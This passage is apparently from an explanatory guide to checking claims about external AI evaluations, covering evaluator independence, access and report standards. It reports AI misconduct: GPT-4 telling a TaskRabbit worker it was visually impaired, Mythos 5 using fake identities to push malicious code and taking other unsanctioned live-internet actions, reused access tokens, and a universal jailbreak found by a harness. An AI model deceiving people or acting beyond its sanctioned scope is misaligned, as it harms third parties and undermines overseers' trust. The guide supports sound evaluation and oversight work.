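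But this objection applies to certifying that a model is safe. An audit could have the more modest aim of establishing whether a developer ran the test it described on the model it released, whether the published score matches the records, and whether an outside evaluator's finding appears in the system card as the evaluator wrote it. None of this requires a mature science of AI safety, so AISI's scepticism about certification is compatible with a legal duty to have claims like these checked. Such a duty would fill the most obvious gap in the present arrangements, although the checks would not establish whether the test was a good one.

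| Party | What it must check | What it may check | What it can see | What happens if it does not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its most capable models' risks, under EU law; it must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk in California | Any outsider's claim about its model | The model and its own tests, but not always the evaluator's transcripts | Possible EU fines, state penalties, FTC orders or shareholder lawsuits, depending on the failure |
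| Evaluator | Whatever its contract requires | Its own results, and the developer's where access allows | Its own transcripts and what the developer shares | Usually only damage to its reputation |
| European Commission | No particular public claim | Compliance and systemic risk, through questions or its own tests | Model Reports, and employee-level access if it demands it | The claim stands; by 6 December 2026 it had announced only requests for information in the two inquiries |
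| US regulators | No particular public claim | Misleading statements within their powers | Published documents and what they can compel | The claim stands; the FTC and SEC have acted against smaller companies over AI claims |
| Government testing institute | Nothing by law, in AISI's case | Models that developers agree to share | Sometimes unreleased models and versions without safeguards | No penalty |
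| Journalist | Accuracy, as a professional duty | Both sides' accounts and the original report | Mostly published material | A correction, or occasionally a defamation claim |
| Buyer or investor | Usually nothing, though underwriters need to investigate if they want a defence | Whatever it can negotiate | Mostly published material, unless a contract gives more | It bears the loss, or sues afterwards |

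## Finding the original report and the exact claim

Anyone checking a claim about an external evaluation should start with the evaluator's own report. Later accounts are shorter and often leave out the test conditions, which determine what the result means.

### Tracing the claim back

The usual route is to follow links from the news article to the evaluator's announcement, and from there to the full report. It is easy to stop at the announcement. For example, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the blog post about the Mythos 5 incident, summarizes a 35-page technical report that contains the exact prompt the models received. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, found its inclusion especially interesting because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the prompts from their own incidents. Public catalogues can save some searching. AI Incident Database's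 *Incident 1633* (2026), the entry for this case, links to the technical report and lists some of the press coverage.

The next step is to compare the evaluator's report with the developer's summary. This can add information as well as expose differences. For example, OpenAI (2026) described what its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done in much more detail than AISI's blog post on the same incident did. It is also important to check that both documents are about the same test. Last summer Anthropic published an analysis of separate incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, and noted that the analysis did not cover AISI's test. A reader in a hurry could easily mistake those findings for findings about AISI's test.

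SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, makes the comparison easier by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. It does this to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It also publishes corrections, so there may be a later version to check. If an evaluator has published nothing, the developer's summary may be the only source. The claim should then be attributed to the developer, as in "OpenAI says that the testers found" rather than "the testers found".

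Quotations need checking too. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, quotes AISI as saying it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, in the real world". AISI's page has the words "without specific prompting" between "this clearly" and "in the real world". The article may have dropped them, or AISI may have added them later. A copy of the page saved on the day the article was published would show which. Without those words, readers can't tell from the quotation that nobody had instructed the model to deceive people.

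### Restating the claim in one sentence

Once the checker has the original report, they should rewrite the claim as one sentence that includes the model version, the task, the conditions, the number of runs, the result and who observed it. If the report omits any of these details, the checker should note that in the sentence. A claim with missing details may still be true, but nobody can check it properly.

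| Part of the sentence | What to find out | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model or checkpoint, and its reasoning setting | Treating an early version as the released product |
| Task | What the model had to do | Calling a simulated network "a company's network" |
| Conditions | Safeguards, tools, internet access, instructions and budget | Leaving out that the safeguards were off |
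| Number of runs | Runs for this model, and attempts allowed per task | Using the total for several models |
| Result | What counted as success or misconduct, and how often it happened | Counting actions as if they were runs |
| Observer | Who ran the test and who judged the result | Giving a developer's own finding to an outsider |

The number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score greatly. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt allowed per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Either figure could appear in a headline as "the model's score".

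### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A famous story from 2023 shows how much of an evaluator's notes the popular version can leave out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy themselves. In one exercise, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, who asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

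In ARC's notes, GPT-4 acted with much less independence than in the popular retelling, where it decided to hire a human and lied to achieve its goal. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher operated the website for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who went through the notes in 2023, pointed out that a human had also suggested using TaskRabbit. Researchers learned of the model's plan to hide that it was an AI because they had asked it to reason aloud.

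OpenAI's system card mostly left out the researcher's role and said simply that the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker. Many journalists worked from the card. They also tended to leave out ARC's overall finding, reported in the same card, that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

A fair restatement would be that in one exercise in early 2023, ARC observed an early version of GPT-4 falsely tell a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. It would also include the fact that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website. The result is still interesting because nobody told the model to lie. But it is a single example chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this, and it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have carried out the plan alone.

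### Three kinds of claim

The restated sentence should also match what the test was designed to find out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts most claims into three kinds. Each needs a different harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model carry out a task.

| Claim | How to set up the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
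| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do a type of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, elicitation advice, effort and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | The shared set-up, costs and known limitations |
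| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards are good enough against a given attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack method, the harness and the effort allowed |

Capability claims depend heavily on the budget. When AISI raised the budget in its cyber range tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small units of text), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as performance at that budget and treat it as a lower bound. The claim that "the model cannot complete the range" would need far more support.

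In a comparison, consistency matters more than getting the best from each system. METR uses the same tasks and scoring method for every model whose time horizon it estimates in a batch. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models. However, a model may score below its full ability on a shared harness, so even the highest-scoring model may be capable of more than its score shows.

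The results of a safeguard test depend on what kind of attacker the testers imagine. AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the same bypass throughout a conversation with GPT-5.5, and found a universal jailbreak for the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test that used only simple prompts might have missed it, and could have supported a claim about resistance to simple prompts but not one about expert attackers. Conversely, a test with an unrealistically large budget can make an attack look more likely than it is.

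OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own product. This is sensible because many users rely on Codex and the model may perform worse without it. Strong elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous, which suggests that the advice is not simply self-serving, but it also makes the model look more capable, which helps sales.

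The bigger gap is that the playbook does not cover claims about misalignment or propensity, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. AISI's findings about Mythos 5 are claims of this kind. The playbook's list of details is still useful for claims that a model deceived or attacked someone, but the playbook doesn't specify what evidence is enough.

### What a report should state

OpenAI wants future standards to require six kinds of detail about evaluations of models that act over many steps, subject to security and confidentiality. Evaluators would have to state the claim being tested and describe the tasks well enough for readers to see what they measure. They would also have to identify the system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, and give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. They would have to explain how they elicited the result and how they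 checked for problems that could distort it, such as reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut).

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, overlaps with OpenAI's list, but its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers can use it as a checklist for the reports they publish with new models. Like OpenAI's list, it includes the model version and elicitation methods. It also includes items that OpenAI's list omits, including how humans perform on the same test and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that information, a reader who knows exactly how a test was run still can't tell whether a score of 60% is alarming.

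OpenAI's list is better suited to a test like AISI's, in which a model works for hours with tools, because the harness and the budget can affect the result so much. A checker can reasonably use OpenAI's list for the conditions and STREAM for the interpretation. The Canadian government's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, adds that evaluators should state the intent of a test and the context of use it is meant to inform, which helps prevent people from reusing a result for a purpose the test wasn't meant to serve.

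### When the evidence does not support the conclusion

A reader who finds the original report may discover that the quotation is accurate but the conclusion has little support. In company reports, developers have often listed test results and declared that the model is below a danger threshold without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them over its threshold for high risk. Its models matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four tests it reported of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of the threshold or what score would have crossed it. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help people through the key stages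 of making a weapon, but the results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not say what those thresholds meant.

These omissions don't show that the conclusions were wrong. Google DeepMind's results on cyberattacks at the time were low enough that its reassurance was believable without much argument. Developers also have good reasons to keep some details of weapons tests private. But that only partly excuses the omissions, because a company can usually say what result would have changed its mind without publishing a dangerous question.

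In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these three because the documentation was among the most detailed available, but they found room for improvement in all of them. The weaker areas included examples of test material and full lists of elicitation conditions. Each report also had useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could have improved their reports by copying one another.

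METR still found this fault in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That is one section of one report, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. METR also had non-public material, and a reader with only the published version would find it much harder to notice such a weakness or to tell whether the company left out better evidence.

### The numbers in AISI's incident report

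AISI's August report is good for practice because it states most of the conditions. Its headline result is that models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI calls an action "unsanctioned" if it went beyond the scope of the test, for example by targeting a real person.

Neither figure gives a rate for any one model. The 122 runs covered seven models that behaved very differently, so 10 in 122 (8%) is an average across them. AISI explains that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. They were therefore not separate incidents, and dividing 19 by 122 (16%) does not give a meaningful rate.

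A better calculation uses AISI's breakdown by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions over 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and took the other two actions in a single run, so the remaining 9 affected runs were Mythos 5's. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions was therefore 9 in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. AISI did not name those models (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, 2026), so a reader cannot tell whether any other particular model behaved well in this test or never took part.

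Even the separate rates are weak evidence of how these models behave elsewhere. Internet access was open, and the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse, were off. The exercise was also designed to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, not to measure misconduct.

According to a reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on Schneier's post, AISI also sometimes gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the other range, which made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its intended scope. The same reader quotes the prompt as telling agents "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but agents also broke rules in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the wrong instructions are only part of the explanation. It would be more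 useful to report a separate rate for the runs with correct instructions.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. That agent was presumably Mythos 5, since AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions by any other model. Sol might have behaved differently if AISI had tested it alone.

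If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 11% to 35% for 9 in 43, and about 0.5% to 15% for 1 in 35. But some agents built on what others had left behind, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

AISI's later simulations show how much the set-up matters. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. These results don't show that Mythos 5's misconduct rate rose from July's 21%, because the July figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the real internet, while the later one counts attempts at a specific kind of attack in a simulation.

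The claim about Mythos 5 can be restated so that a second person could check every part of it: "Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI observed Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 9 of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge. The model's cyber classifiers were off, it had open internet access, and some of the prompts for the challenge were faulty."

The developers' summaries mostly agree with AISI. OpenAI gives the same total of 19 events and attributes two of them to its own model. It describes the second as an attempt to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The attempt failed. OpenAI refers to Anthropic only as "another lab", so a reader of its post alone would not learn which model was responsible for most of the events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions "a series of unauthorized actions" by Mythos 5 and confirms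 that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

Whether the models disobeyed anyone is more debatable. Schneier read the prompt and concluded that they had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken them. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI likewise says it never specifically told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). So "unsanctioned" fairly describes what Mythos 5 did, but "defied its instructions" would go further than the evidence.

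### Whether any model escaped

AISI said that the incident was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". AISI had opened the internet connection itself, and it found no agent that tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. Constantin reported the opposite the next day, under a headline that AI agents "escaped their tests", and described them in the article as "breaking out of safety tests".

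Constantin's headline also covers a second case, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular. According to OpenAI, Irregular had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the target's fictional name happened to match a real domain. Neither case was an escape in the technical sense. In ordinary English, "escaped their tests" could just mean that the agents' actions reached beyond the exercise, which is true of both cases, but most readers will probably picture a model getting past a barrier.

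Other journalists took more care. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* quotes AISI's denial and presents it as a critical difference from earlier incidents. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that internet access was "not due to sandbox escape", and finds the attacks unsurprising because the agents had that access and the classifiers were disabled. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* states plainly that the agents did not break out, despite its dramatic headline.

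The confusion comes partly from grouping several incidents together. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents escaped containment in the Hugging Face case, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. DHInsights lists AISI's case among examples of AI "hopping out of its sandbox", but then distinguishes that case from the containment failures. The AI Incident Database files a Washington Post article about models "breaking out of their cages" under AISI's incident, but the article opens with OpenAI's, so someone who finds the headline there could easily apply it to the wrong test.

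The difference matters because a sandbox that a model has defeated needs to be made stronger, whereas AISI's main remedies are tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. AISI has an interest in saying that its sandbox held, and it planned an outside review by METR. But its explanation is unflattering because it amounts to admitting that AISI left the connection open without watching closely enough. Both developers also agree that the access was deliberate.

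Smaller changes of wording can also mislead. Reuters reported in *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) that an agent created fake identities "to gain unauthorised access to secure systems". According to AISI, the agent used them to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. That code could have led to access later, but Reuters' wording suggests that the agent logged in under a false name. Moon's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (2026), names both companies, although Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

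Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* misapplies AISI's word "unprompted". AISI used it to describe the deception of a real person. The agents had been prompted to carry out cyberattacks, since their task was to attack the simulated networks.

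## Judging whether the evaluator was independent and had enough access

After finding the evaluator's own report, a checker has to judge whether the evaluator was free to publish its findings and had enough access to support them. Academics are often free to publish but lack access, while a contractor inside the company may see nearly everything and still need permission to publish.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. This definition is demanding, so it is more useful for finding where an evaluation falls short than for sorting evaluators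 into independent and not independent.

### Six questions about the evaluator

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Donors, a public budget, or a fixed fee that the report discloses | A reward that depends on the findings, or no answer | The evaluator's funding page and the report's disclosures |
| Who chose the scope? | The evaluator, or both parties with the evaluator free to add questions | The developer picked the tests | The methods section, and the developer's safety framework |
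| Who could edit or block the report? | The evaluator had the final say, apart from narrow redactions that it could disclose | The developer had to approve the whole text | A redaction statement, or contract excerpts |
| What could the evaluator see? | The model version and non-public information that the claim depends on | Only the public product, for a claim about the model without safeguards | The report's account of access, and the system card |
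| How long did it have? | Enough time to change the tests after seeing the first results | A few days before release | Dates of access and number of staff |
| Does it need the developer for future work? | It has a legal right of access, or many unrelated clients | One developer supplies most of its access or income, or its staff want jobs there | Conflict-of-interest policies and staff disclosures, though few reports address it directly |

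If the report leaves a question open, the checker can ask the evaluator. If the evaluator's contract forbids it to answer, that restriction is also useful to know about.

Payment probably gets more attention than it deserves. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and a fixed fee leaves an evaluator fairly independent if the client is one of many. Undisclosed funding is worse because readers can't allow for it, as critics complained when OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Payment in kind is easy to overlook, such as the large amount of computing needed to test a frontier model, which developers often supply free. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, since the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator that takes no money may therefore still depend on the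 developer for the computing it needs.

The developer usually decides whether an outside test happens at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on having third parties repeat its evaluations, because its promise of outside testing depends on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's more thorough assessments, which it calls Deep Dives, may include outside evaluators, but its Safety Advisory Group decides whether to ask for them. A test with a narrow scope is acceptable if the report states that scope, but it becomes a problem when a developer cites the test to support a broad claim.

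A list of participants may not show who controlled the test. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and the report credits its staff as co-authors. Singapore and the UK led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model. Citing Kenya's participation as independent confirmation of the results would therefore be claiming too much. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed a test without controlling the resources it ran on never had more than partial independence.

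The developer's power to edit the report matters most to readers, because the developer can use it to hide the answers to the other five questions. Letting the developer correct factual errors is harmless, and letting it remove trade secrets is often reasonable, but letting it approve the whole text is much harder to defend. If the developer can remove anything, the evaluator needs the right to tell readers that the developer removed something and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. Otherwise, readers can't tell a complete report from one missing its most damaging findings.

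### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to turn questions like these into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's founding members as Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, AVERI and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and evaluators fill in a checklist to show whether they met its conditions.

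Under Section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Owning the evaluator would break this rule, but paying it an ordinary fee would not obviously do so, since a customer doesn't normally control a supplier.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest clearly. One checklist question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any ownership stake a competitor has in it. An evaluator with a conflict can still comply by disclosing it.

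AEF-1 also covers working conditions, which Adan and colleagues summarise:

- **Access:** evaluators need at least open-ended query access, meaning that they can put their own questions to the model. Ideally they can also examine its internal workings.
- **Computing:** they need enough to explore, and to revise their tests as they learn.
- **Time:** they need enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
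- **Transparency:** they explain their methods.

These are minimum conditions, and "enough" leaves a lot to judgement. An evaluator who can only send open-ended queries to a public model could meet the access condition, so compliance with AEF-1 does not mean that anyone tested the model without safeguards. Compliance does make it harder for a developer to give an evaluator a fixed list of prompts and call the result independent. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access. It cannot help a reader notice evaluators who never got access.

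Adoption is at an early stage. As examples, the forum cites a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and SecureBio's principles. All three organisations are founding members, so these examples mostly show that the forum's members use their own standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* mentions that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, which is better evidence of wider acceptance.

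### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 the forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, after several chief executives, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

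1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
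3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits. Evaluators also need funding that they can trust to continue after they have published bad news.
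5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The letter's requirements are much stricter than AEF-1's. Under AEF-1, a test through an ordinary query interface can be enough, while under the letter's terms evaluators would see the same systems, data and physical spaces as the company's own risk staff. The fourth condition is the least developed, because the letter leaves open who should provide the funding. A company whose main asset is knowing how to train models could also redact a great deal as "intellectual property", so the time limit may matter more than the list of permitted reasons.

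Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, and would gain work if companies accepted the letter's conditions. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and a financial auditor would recognise most of them. The letter says that someone needs to codify and enforce conditions like these, and that embedded evaluation should not replace wider access for other researchers.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

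In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. His simplest objection is that the checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer now, so it misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is waiting for an offer. Scientific journals normally count competing interests from the past several years. *PNAS*, for example, goes back 48 months.

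Bak-Coleman reports that one person on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. In another case Bak-Coleman gives, a researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the May report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist in that report doesn't show the earlier job.

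These cases are fairly convincing evidence of a gap in the checklist, but weaker evidence against the evaluators. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR seems to have disclosed a conflict that the checklist had no specific question about. Section 2.4 also requires disclosure of relevant conflicts in general, which would surely include a pending job offer. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and the forum could fix this gap by adding one more.

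AEF-1 restricts control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly restrict control by its rivals. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman concedes that he can't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues.

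Another gap is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses all payment from developers could still rely on a foundation whose founder owns shares in one. It is hard to say which way this would bias the findings. A shareholder might prefer reassuring results, but many people fund AI safety work because they are worried, and they might prefer alarming ones. Readers would need to know about the stake in either case.

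Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest to answer. An evaluator who wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to be gentle, and a disclosure form doesn't remove that incentive. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and by August METR staff were working inside Anthropic with more access than before. That is some evidence that criticism doesn't end the relationship, though outsiders would not see any criticism that an evaluator had softened in advance. AISI reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1, which doesn't prove retaliation but shows how easily a developer can withhold access. A legal right of entry, like the one the European Commission now has, would reduce the incentive to be gentle more than any standard that evaluators write for themselves.

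The only response Bak-Coleman describes came after the first part of his critique, when people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. The second part appeared on 3 December 2026, so the forum has had little time to answer it. The forum could argue that few people understand frontier models well, and that many of them have worked at the companies that build them, so a standard that excluded everyone with such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work. That argument supports letting these people take part, but it doesn't address Bak-Coleman's main demand, which is that evaluators disclose the connection.

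### Why access alone is not evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. The paper argues the point in its title and discusses how to make the results of these evaluations useful.

A press release claiming that "independent experts had full access to our systems" describes an opportunity to collect evidence, but leaves out what the experts looked at, what they found and what would have worried them. Experts with access can still be unsure what the evidence means. In its November report on Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

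A checker should look for how the evaluator used its access to reach its conclusion. The report should give the question, the records or model versions the evaluator examined to answer it, and what it found in them. If a developer describes the access at length but the findings in one sentence, the checker learns mostly how open the developer was.

### Degrees of access

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what that means in practice. Researchers who tried to define this distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and they propose three levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs but know little else about the model. With grey-box access, they get a partial view of how the model produces its answers, along with substantial information about the model. With white-box access, they can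 examine the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and they get comprehensive information.

More access mainly reduces the risk of missing something, so it matters most when a test finds nothing dangerous. Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need white-box access to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. While the EU's rules were in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly argued for access to weights and infrastructure, saying that testing through an ordinary interface cannot detect some systemic risks.

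The level of access should match the claim, so black-box access is sometimes the right kind. If the claim is that a public chatbot resists misuse, a test through the public interface is fair because real attackers will have only that interface. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that access shapes the whole method, so it is useful to ask whether the evaluator chose its method to suit the question or had no other option.

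Evaluators also need enough time. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so evaluators need to repeat their tests, and they need more time if the first results suggest a new test. An evaluator with only a week may have to report just the results of its standard tests.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale in their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give, which depends on the auditor's access and on how much the auditor has to trust the company.

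| Level | Kind of audit | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, which relies heavily on what the company provides | The claims hold up if the company was honest and left out nothing important | Yes |
| AAL-2 | A broader audit with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | The company's wider practices also support its claims, with moderate confidence | Partly |
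| AAL-3 | Much deeper and more sustained checking | Serious undisclosed problems are unlikely | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification built to withstand deception | The claims hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, according to a summary by the security consultancy RockCyber. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. No outside assessment today can rule out deliberate concealment by the developer, and any report that suggests otherwise is suspect. For most claims, this matters less than it might seem, because misleading summaries and badly designed tests are probably much more common than elaborate fraud, and AAL-1 can catch many of those problems.

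### The security case for limiting access

Developers have real reasons to restrict what outsiders see. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, warned in 2024 that outside access could expose trade secrets, people's private data, and the controls that prevent misuse. It also warned that researchers may face legal claims for breaking a company's terms of service.

The weights are the most sensitive item. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. Each additional organisation given access is another target for thieves, and a small non-profit will usually have weaker defences than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Details of training methods are also sensitive because they could help competitors or hostile governments catch up.

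Good evaluators can reduce these risks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers can also keep the weights on their own machines and let evaluators run experiments there, or provide access through a programming interface, as NTIA suggested.

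Security is therefore a good argument for controlling how evaluators get access, and a weaker one for denying it. It also justifies some limits on what an evaluator publishes, but those limits can make the findings harder for outsiders to check. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

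### Applying the questions to METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has published its terms in unusual detail. Its May 2026 report on four companies included an AEF-1 checklist, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used. In November, METR published a deeper assessment of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself.

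**Payment.** METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This supports METR's independence, though Adan and colleagues would add a qualification about the free credits.

Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A company that invites an evaluator can choose who examines it and when. The subject was still uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose chief executive called for an industry slowdown while METR was doing its review.

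**Redaction.** Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This is broader than the open letter recommends, although METR had started work a month before the letter came out. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it had shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

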